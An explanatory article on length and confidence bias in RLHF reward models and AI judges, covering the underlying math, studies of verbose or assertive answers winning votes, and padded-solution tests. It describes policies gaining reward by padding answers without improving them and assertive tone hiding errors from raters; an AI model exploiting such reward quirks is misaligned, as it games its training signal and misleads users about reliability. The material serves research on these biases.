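# Length Bias in Reward Models and Its Operational Consequences

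## What does it mean for a reward model to be biased toward length?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like that answer. Developers of chat assistants use it to train a language model to write answers that score well. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks this method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's question. They collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Then they use the reward model to rate answers written by the language model, now called the policy, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In 2026 developers also use instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but RLHF still influences an assistant's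 style the most. Lambert lists length bias among its unexpected problems.

Length bias is, roughly, a change in a reward model's score that comes from an answer's length rather than its quality.

### From preferences to a score

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it produces a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At every step the policy gives some probability to stopping, and training can raise or lower that probability. A policy can therefore learn to write longer answers in the same way that it learns a vocabulary or a tone.

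The raw material for a reward model is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a judge liked better. To turn such labels into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden strength *r(x, y)*, and that the first answer beats the second with probability

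$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[r(x,\,y_1)\, -\, r(x,\,y_2)\right]}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each response an even chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)), where σ is the logistic function that converts the score difference into a probability.

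That loss rewards any feature that helps predict which answer won, whether or not the feature reflects quality. Suppose judges picked the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A reward model that used only length could then predict their choices better than chance by scoring the longer answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data determine the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no predicted choice, so an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

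### What the policy optimises

A policy that chased the reward without restraint would soon write text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, normally the model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

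The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when policy and reference policy agree exactly. This objective has a known best solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

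The formula multiplies the probability that the reference policy gave to an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. β sets how steeply this factor grows. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy, while a small β lets modest differences in reward outweigh differences in the reference policy's probabilities.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) set β to 0.04 in the standard runs of *A Long Way to Go*, their study of length in RLHF. At that value, the 0.4-point lead from the example above multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by exp(10), or about 22,000. At 0.12, the value in their runs with a stronger penalty, the factor is about 28. These figures describe the theoretical optimum, which a finite training run may not come close to reaching. But they show how a mild 60-to-40 preference for longer answers in the data can become a near-certainty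 in the policy.

Only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce quite different policies, and a reward model's accuracy at predicting which answer is preferred does not show how strongly it will affect the length of the policy's answers.

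### The methods in use

Four methods recur in the literature on length.

- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** samples answers, scores them and updates the policy in small steps. Its clipping rule, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to change the policy's probabilities by more than a set fraction in one update. A second network, the value function, estimates the reward to expect, so that the update responds to answers that did better or worse than that.
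- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)**, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original work), subtracts the group's average reward from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation.
- **Best-of-N selection** involves no training of the policy. The system samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.
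- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with a reward that stays implicit in the policy's own probabilities.

Best-of-N and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt. The formula for the best policy amounts to the same comparison, because a bonus given to every answer to a prompt cancels out. So the push toward longer or shorter answers comes from differences in reward *within* a prompt.

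### Correlation, bias and inflation

Consider a person who asks an assistant: "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean my bathroom?" Here are three possible answers.

- **Short:** "No. Together they release chlorine gas, which is toxic."
- **Padded:** "That is a great question, and it is one that many people ask. When it comes to cleaning a bathroom, safety matters. The answer is no: do not mix bleach and vinegar, because together they release chlorine gas, and chlorine gas is toxic."
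- **Fuller:** "No. Together they release chlorine gas, which is toxic. If you have already mixed them, leave the room at once, get into fresh air, and call a poison centre if you are coughing or short of breath. Stay out until the smell has gone."

The short answer is enough for someone still choosing a cleaning product. The padded answer takes more than forty words to tell that person the same thing. The fuller answer is about as long as the padded one, but for someone with a bucket of the mixture at their feet, the added information matters most. Excess length, the part of an answer beyond what the user needed, therefore depends on the user as well as the text.

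Suppose that a reward model scores the short answer 1.0, the padded answer 1.4 and the fuller answer 2.0. Reward and length have a positive **correlation** here. They would still be correlated if the padded answer scored 1.0, the same as the short one, because the fuller answer would still be long and highly rated. A correlation pooled over many prompts is even harder to interpret. Some questions call for an essay and others for a single word, and score shifts that depend only on the prompt can raise or lower the correlation even though they don't push the policy toward longer or shorter answers.

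The **length bias** in the example is the 0.4 points between the short answer and the padded one, where the content is the same and only the length differs. The full point between the short answer and the fuller one mixes the effect of length with the value of the safety advice. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put the distinction in the language of causal inference. Let *W* = 1 mark a long answer and *W* = 0 a short one. The usual measurement compares averages over whatever answers happen to be in the data:

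$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0]$$

The causal effect compares each answer with a version of itself that differs in length alone, written *Y*(1) and *Y*(0):

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

The correlation between reward and length can differ greatly from the causal effect of length on reward. Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. When they compared average rewards, a reward model appeared to penalise reviews for starting with a vowel, and the apparent penalty grew with the number of errors, although the true effect of the first letter should be close to zero. For length in leading reward models, comparing averages again gave much larger effects than their causal estimate, and they suggested that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the cruder method. Their own estimate relies on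 a language model's attempts to change only an answer's length, and there is no ground truth for how well those rewrites succeed. Still, a correlation between reward and length is weak evidence of bias on its own.

Measuring length bias also requires deciding what to hold fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) hold correctness fixed. They used school mathematics problems, where a solution can be longer without being less correct, and built three answers to each: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). They define an unbiased reward model as one that picks the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. All five reward models they tested were biased, but not all in the same direction. An older model favoured verbose answers. Several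 newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised long answers so heavily that concise incorrect answers sometimes scored higher than verbose correct ones. Length bias can therefore be negative, and a reward model with a negative bias is no safer to rely on than one with a positive bias.

Quality includes more than correctness, though. A reader may reasonably find a 477-word solution worse than a 171-word one that reaches the same result, and a reward model that deducts a little for the extra reading is then tracking quality. No reader would defend a deduction that outweighs being right. Fein and colleagues likewise aim for a reward in which verbosity does not by itself make a wrong answer win, rather than one that ignores length everywhere.

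Correlation and bias are properties of a reward model, while **output inflation** is a property of a policy whose answers grow during training without becoming correspondingly more useful. When Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three datasets, average answers went from 100 to 230 tokens on open-ended questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in dialogue. The growth is easy to see, but whether it is inflation depends on what the new tokens contain. If the policy used to give the short answer about bleach, switching to the padded answer helps nobody, but switching to the fuller one helps some users. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimise where it brings more information.

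Growth in output length during training doesn't show that a reward model is biased toward length. If a policy initially leaves out information users need, its answers will get longer even under an unbiased reward. Conversely, a biased reward may produce little growth if the KL penalty coefficient β is large or if answers are already near a length cap, as they were for the technical questions that Singhal and colleagues studied.

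### An early measurement

OpenAI researchers encountered all of this in one of the first large applications of RLHF to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and asked human labelers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Even within that narrow range, the policies learned to write longer summaries.

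To estimate how much of the success came from length, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labelers' choices from which policy wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length. With this control, labelers' preference for the RLHF summaries over the originals fell by about 5%, and the largest policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time. At that size, length accounted for about a third of the advantage of human feedback over training on human-written summaries alone.

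A third is a lot for summaries of only a few dozen tokens, but it isn't all waste. The regression removes every benefit that correlates with length, and labelers rated the RLHF summaries especially highly for coverage, meaning how much of the post's important content they included. Stiennon and colleagues noted that deciding how to trade brevity against coverage is part of the task, and that a longer summary may be the better one.

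Their test of the reward model came closer to isolating bias. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the versions before and after. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A fuller breakdown in the appendix gives slightly different figures for shortening edits, 76.2% and 66.0%, and also covers edits that made a summary longer, which people preferred 88.6% of the time and the reward model 89.2%. The reward model therefore fell behind human judgment only when the improvement shortened the summary. People also preferred the shortening edits less often than the lengthening ones. The shortening edits may have been smaller improvements, or part of the bias toward length may already have been in the human judgments that reward models learn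 from.

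## Do people and AI judges prefer longer, more confident answers?

People comparing two chatbot answers pick the longer one more often than not, and so do most AI judges, which are language models prompted to make the same comparison. This preference is slight in some datasets, strong in others, and reversed on certain tasks. Longer answers also tend to contain more, so people and AI judges may be choosing them partly for their content.

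### What human votes show

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared preferred and rejected answers in 14 common preference datasets and found that the preferred ones were generally longer. They present this as a bias in human labelling, but GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in one of the datasets, and a reward model chose them in another.

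A difference in average length doesn't show how often the longer answer wins. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find out. It looks for short written rules, such as "select the more polite output", that let a language model reproduce the labels in a preference dataset. A rule unrelated to the labels would get about 50% of them right.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, apply the idea to single traits. A language model marks which answer in each pair is more verbose, more confident or more polite, and the researchers compare its marks with the recorded choices. They report the agreement as a "strength":

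$$\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

Here *p* is the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the preferred answer has more of the trait. Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer has more of the trait than the other. Because relevance cannot exceed 1, a strength of 0.16 means *p* is at least 58%.

| Who chose | Strength of "more verbose" | Agreement is at least |
|---|---|---|
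| Chatbot Arena voters | 0.16 | 58% |
| MultiPref, human experts | 0.30 to 0.32 | 65% to 66% |
| MultiPref, human non-experts | 0.37 | 68.5% |
| MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.38 | 69% |

Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote between answers from two models. The sample covers 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each labelled by two experts, two non-experts and an AI judge. In a third dataset, PRISM, people from many backgrounds discussed controversial topics with chatbots. Their preference for verbose answers was similar to that of the Arena voters.

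The Arena figure of 58% is modest. A rule that always picked the more verbose answer could still miss about two votes in five, so length explains little about any particular vote. However, a reward model learns from the average over thousands of votes, and 58% is close to the 60-to-40 split that training could turn into a near-certainty in the previous section's example.

These results don't show that voters wanted length itself. Arena voters also favoured structured formatting (0.17), answers that looked more factually correct to the AI annotator (0.11) and answers with more examples (0.10), and adding examples usually makes an answer longer. Such counts do show which features predict the labels, and those are the features a reward model can learn. Testing whether length itself affects a judge's choice requires changing the length while keeping everything else the same.

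People prefer longer answers only up to a point. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to rate model outputs from 1 to 5. Ratings rose with length until the outputs became repetitive, and then fell.

### AI judges

AI judges are cheaper than people, so developers use them both to rank models and to label training data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported the first controlled test of whether these judges prefer longer answers. The researchers took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original answer. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer above the original. All the judges failed some of the time, but GPT-4 failed much less often than the others. The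 same judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the reworded repetition caused the failures.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers told AI debaters to argue in 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, debaters did better the more words they used, even against shorter and more truthful arguments.

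*AudioJudge* (2025) tested audio models as judges on pairs of spoken answers that had earned equal ratings but differed in length. All of them favoured the longer recording. The effect on leaderboard rankings was small, because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias did not favour any particular system. But if the same judges labelled training pairs, each tie they broke in favour of length would teach a reward model to prefer longer answers.

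Soumik (2026) wrote 50 pairs of answers for *Judging the Judges*. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge picked the longer answer minus the share where it picked the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias toward the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
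| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means the short answer got only six more votes than the long one, so Claude's preference for short answers is uncertain. The gap between Claude and Llama is much harder to attribute to chance. Soumik also truncated 25 answers so that the longer version was more complete, and all five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. Three of the judges therefore favoured padded answers even though they could usually detect missing content.

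Formatting swayed most of these judges more than length did. When the content was the same, four of the five strongly preferred answers with headings, bullets and bold type to plain prose. On a subsample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%. Since concise answers usually have less formatting, the apparent preference for length in ordinary votes may partly be a preference for formatting. Chatbot Arena's operators have since added a style adjustment to their ranking.

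### Are the judges worse than people?

Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 favored longer answers more than people did. The MultiPref figures agree, though GPT-4 Turbo favored length only slightly more than the non-experts did. A human study by Hu and colleagues complicates this finding. They told three models to answer 805 everyday prompts either concisely or in detail, and compared each answer with GPT-4's ordinary answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 and 25 people who work with language models judged the pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the concise and the detailed answers won.

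| Model that answered | People: concise → detailed | GPT-4 judge: concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.8 → 61.6 | 16.0 → 65.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.7 → 46.1 | 11.1 → 50.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 9.2 → 45.5 | 13.2 → 42.7 |

People judged the concise answers more harshly than GPT-4 did, for all three models. When GPT-4 wrote the answers, moving from concise to detailed gained 50.8 points with human judges and 49.9 with GPT-4 as the judge. The gain was also larger with human judges for the other two models. So AI judges don't always overvalue length compared with people; whether they do depends on the judge, the people and the answers. Lamparth and colleagues similarly note that an estimate of how much a reward depends on a feature can change with whether people or an AI supply the labels.

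### Tasks where shorter answers win

Most of these tests use open-ended questions to a general assistant, where there is nearly always more to add. On narrower tasks, the preference for longer answers can reverse. Fronset, a company that sells automatic model selection, compared the answers its AI judges preferred with the ones they passed over in *Answer Length Sways Judges, and the Direction Depends on the Task*, using measurements from October 2026.

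| Task | Preferred answer (average tokens) | Passed-over answer (average tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a text's language | 58 | 268 |
| Translation | 1,150 | 1,699 |
| Summarising content | 3,333 | 2,203 |
| Analysing a document against a profile | 6,422 | 3,405 |

The type of task only roughly predicts whether judges prefer longer answers. Judges preferred longer outputs when models extracted factual claims from documents, but shorter ones when models refined such claims.

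These figures are averages over whatever the models happened to write, with no control for quality. A 268-token answer to a request to name a language probably contains something other than the name, and the judges may have marked it down for that. Fronset says that it cannot tell how much of a score gap comes from length. The reversal still matters for training, because a reward model that learned a single length bonus from open-ended chat would wrongly favor longer translations.

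### Is it length or information?

Hu and colleagues argue that judges respond to length mainly because longer answers carry more information. They write the quality that a judge *e* sees in an answer *z* to a prompt *x* as

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \;\propto\; D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

*D* is **desirability**, the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, not on length. *H* is **information mass**, the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which grows with varied content but not with repetition.

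To test the first term, the researchers changed GPT-4's answers while keeping information mass roughly constant. GPT-4 also judged the results against its own ordinary answers, so an unchanged set would score 50%. Repeating each answer three times lowered the win rate below 50%, although a judge that simply counted words would have favoured the longer text. Telling the model to write at length about broad, unrelated details lowered the win rate much further, as did asking for illogical or toxic answers. Asking for logical answers raised it.

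To test the second term, information mass, Hu and colleagues varied the amount of information in answers without changing their desirability. This produced the concise and detailed answers in the earlier table. As predicted, detailed answers ranked above ordinary ones, and ordinary ones above concise ones. They also had GPT-4 write answers under five length limits. Against ordinary answers averaging 364 words, the win rate rose from 21% for answers of about 146 words to 71% at about 708 words. It fell to 67% at about 913 words, although information mass was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to falling desirability, since very long answers tend to lose consistency.

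The experiments give good evidence that much of GPT-4's preference for longer answers comes from how much information they contain. They are weaker evidence that the preference is justified, because entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not how much the reader needed. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a certain tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of well over 500 words about context, nuance and respectful discourse, while people preferred a much shorter one. The long answer had a lot of information mass, but most of it was unnecessary for someone who wanted a yes or a no.

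The triple paste is also crude padding. Rewording a list is subtler, and it fooled most of the judges of 2023. Soumik's expanded answers should have earned ties but still won extra votes from Llama and both Gemini models, so some of those judges' preference for length has no justification in content. The results for truncated answers also show a preference for length, but one that is easy to defend.

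The MultiPref labels allow a rough guess at how much of people's preference for long answers comes from poor judgment. Experts favoured verbosity with a strength of about 0.31, against 0.37 for non-experts. Assuming experts are better at telling information from padding, better judgment removes only about a sixth of the non-experts' preference. Experts may simply share most of the bias, but the comparison does not support the idea that people like long answers mainly because they are careless.

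### Confidence

An answer can sound more certain without getting any longer, so confidence needs tests of its own. Hosking and colleagues ran the most direct one. They had five models write product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions, with a hidden instruction that set the tone. One version told the model to be cautious and uncertain, and another told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". One group of crowdworkers rated quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each output was. The researchers checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of outputs with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

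| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, which had the most. They reported errors at a little over half the researchers' rate for cautious outputs, but at only about a tenth of it for assertive ones. The instructions asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many may have skipped this step because the tone was confident.

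The researchers set the tone themselves, so this is better evidence of causation than a correlation in existing votes. But they knew what they were looking for and calculated their percentages from a small number of errors. Changing the tone also changed other things, since cautious outputs tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall ratings (0.68), but the direction of cause is unclear, since people may perceive a good answer as more confident. Hosking and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that training passes this preference on to models. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that RLHF caused the difference.

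Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same preference for confidence in four datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. They searched the answers for phrases that strengthen a claim ("I'm certain") and phrases that weaken it ("I'm not sure, maybe"). Raters disliked expressions of doubt but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, did not favour expressions of certainty. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and weakeners in 4.47% and 5.02% respectively. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The reward model also penalised hedging, as the next section reports.

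The gap is small, and bias may not explain all of it. When Zhou and colleagues had language models answer multiple-choice exam questions, answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time, and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. If hedged answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters had a good reason to reject some of them. Counting hedging words in existing preference labels can't show whether raters were reacting to the hedging or to the errors.

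Findeis and colleagues found that Arena voters favoured answers that make "more confident statements", with a strength of 0.10. This need not contradict the result on strengtheners, because the two studies measured confidence differently. Zhou and colleagues counted explicit phrases, while the AI annotator in *Feedback Forensics* judged the whole answer, which can sound confident just by leaving out doubt. The two studies agree on admitted limits or uncertainty, a trait that scored −0.05 in the Arena votes.

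Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the agent or look the answer up. People relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time after an opening such as "I'm certain it's", and equally often after a plain opening with no marker of certainty or doubt. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Removing a hedge therefore has about the same effect on readers as replacing it with a claim of certainty.

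In a second experiment, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback, gaining a point for relying on a correct answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When the agent's wording always matched its accuracy, players made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group got five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Those players averaged 76% in the rounds with misleading wording and only 86% in the later ones, when the wording was reliable again. A third group got five correct answers phrased with needless doubt. They averaged 66% at first but recovered to 98%.

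## What do reward models learn about length and confidence?

The 0.4-point length bonus from the first section's example can arise even if no judge cares about length. Length only has to help predict the labels when the model can't otherwise tell which answer is better.

### How a small skew becomes a bonus

Suppose a developer has 200 preference pairs, and the judges picked the better answer every time. The reward model can identify the better answer in 100 of the pairs but not in the other 100, perhaps because that would take knowledge it lacks. In 60 of the pairs it can't distinguish, the judges picked the longer answer, because longer answers were often more thorough.

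Write the score as

$$r = a\,q + b\,\ell$$

where *q* is the quality that the model can recognise, and ℓ is 1 for the longer answer in a pair and 0 for the shorter one. Training starts with *b* = 0 and adjusts *a* and *b* to make the judges' choices more probable. In the unclear pairs *q* is equal on both sides, so only *b* can help. Let *p* = σ(*b*) be the probability that the model currently gives to the longer answer winning. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair that the longer answer won pushes *b* up by 1 − *p*, and each pair that it lost pushes *b* down by *p*. The total push is

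$$60(1-p) - 40p = 60 - 100p$$

1. At the start, *b* = 0 and *p* = 0.5, so the push is +10.
2. When *b* reaches 0.2, *p* is about 0.55 and the push has halved to about +5.
3. When *b* reaches about 0.41, *p* is 0.6 and the push is zero, so *b* stops there.

The 100 clear pairs don't hold *b* back, because a large enough *a* explains all of them.

The length bonus makes the reward model a better predictor. Without it, the model gets the clear pairs right and guesses on the rest, for about 150 correct out of 200. With it, the model gets 160. Fresh pairs from the same source would show the same improvement because they have the same skew. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes length as this kind of shortcut, with which a reward model can do almost perfectly on held-out data but still misjudge the answers that a policy writes later. In the example, length correlated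 with quality because of how people or models happened to write the answers, so a policy can gain the 0.41 points by padding its answers without improving them.

Collecting more data with the same skew would not help, because *b* would settle at the same value even with 200,000 pairs. Lamparth and colleagues note more generally that many reward functions fit the same preferences equally well, however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

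Real reward models have no separate input for length, but they represent it internally. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) searched two reward models for neurons whose activity tracks an answer's character count or one of four other surface features, such as exclamation marks and bold text. The selected neurons made up less than 2% of the total and were mostly in the early layers. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the final-layer activations of five reward models. In four of them, the classifier ranked a verbose solution above a concise one at least 99.6% of the time. In the fifth, an older model called DeBERTa, the figure was 84%. Yet DeBERTa had by far the largest length bonus, so how clearly a model represents length is a poor guide to how much its score depends on length.

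### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The simplest check for a length bonus is to correlate scores with lengths, and there are two ways to do it. The **pooled correlation** puts the answers to all prompts together:

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \text{corr}_{i,j}\big(r_{ij}, \ell_{ij}\big)$$

where *r* and ℓ are the score and length of answer *j* to prompt *i*. The **within-prompt correlation** is computed separately for each of the *n* prompts and then averaged:

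$$\rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_{j}\big(r_{ij}, \ell_{ij}\big)$$

The two can have opposite signs. Here are made-up scores for three answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Lengths (words) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Name a capital city | 10, 20, 30 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 110, 120, 130 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 |

For each prompt, the score falls steadily as length rises, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. The pooled correlation is +0.95 because the vaccine answers are both longer and higher-scoring than the others. Subtracting 4 points from every vaccine answer changes no predicted choice but lowers the pooled correlation to −1.

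A policy learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the correlation between length and reward within each prompt is what matters for training. Much of the early evidence pooled responses across prompts. Shen and colleagues, for instance, plotted the scores of 4,000 model outputs against their lengths and found a strong correlation. This could partly reflect differences between prompts, if those that call for longer answers also tend to get higher scores.

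Fein and colleagues measured both correlations on the same material, 64 answers to each of 512 everyday instructions from a test set called AlpacaEval. Across their five reward models, the pooled correlation averaged 0.32 in absolute value, and the within-prompt correlation only 0.10. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a similar gap. Reward and length had a pooled correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, but the reward model picked the longest candidate for only 30.8% of prompts. Chance would give 20%, so the model still had a modest preference for length. Even a within-prompt correlation doesn't prove bias, because the longer answers to a prompt may be better.

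### Padded solutions to mathematics problems

The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, described in the first section, avoids this difficulty by holding correctness fixed. A small Llama model attempted each problem, taken from the GSM8K dataset, 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt. The same model then wrote a longer version of the correct one. The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct answer over the incorrect one.

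| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The 2023 DeBERTa reward model can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers here when they are of similar length. It appears accurate when the correct answer is much longer, but only because it favours longer text. A benchmark whose correct answers were much longer than its incorrect ones would hide this failure completely.

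The four newer models can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but padding makes them less accurate. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked a wrong answer over a verbose correct one 44% of the time. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard for reward models when the study appeared, lost the least accuracy.

Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to the newer models' training data, which they say was curated in a way that overcorrected for verbosity. The worked example shows how this could happen. If curation leaves the longer answer winning only 40 of the 100 unclear pairs, *b* settles at −0.41 instead of +0.41. The three Skywork models are consistent with this explanation, since they share a training pipeline but started from different language models, and all penalise length. But nobody retrained one of these models on uncurated data to check, and DeBERTa differs from the others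 in architecture as well as data. The rewriting could also have muddled some solutions, which would justify part of the penalty.

The same five models look quite different when measured by correlation. RewardBench 2, used in the first column, covers safety, reasoning and chat.

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
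| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

All the pooled correlations are positive, including those of the four models that penalise padded solutions. A developer who saw only the first column might decide to deduct points from long answers, which would make the overcorrection worse. The newer models' values in the last column are close to zero, so length barely affects how they rank a policy's ordinary attempts at a problem. The length penalty appears only when someone pads a solution far beyond its normal length. It makes little sense to describe Skywork-Llama-8B as simply favouring or penalising length, because it tends to score longer answers higher on everyday instructions but marks down padded mathematics.

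### Length, structure and jargon in chat

Chat answers have no answer key, so a controlled test needs people to judge the same pairs as the reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites, a method taken from Reber and colleagues, helps cancel out traces that rewriting itself leaves behind. Four open reward models scored each pair, and three people voted on it. The table shows how often the reward models and the people preferred the exaggerated version.

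| Exaggerated feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Structure (such as lists) | 89.5% | About the same |

People chose the lengthened answer only a third of the time, although they tended to choose longer answers in the ordinary votes described in the previous section. This suggests that in those votes they were often choosing the extra content. The reward models favoured the lengthened answer even though it added little new content. They were roughly neutral about jargon, which people clearly disliked. The models' strong preference for lists matched people's.

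The human figure for length comes from 89 pairs, so it could be off by about ten points either way. The rewrites also changed more than length, so some people may have rejected the longer versions because of their style. In one example, a plain ten-word sentence about exercise became a much longer one containing the phrase "muscular fortification through resistance training".

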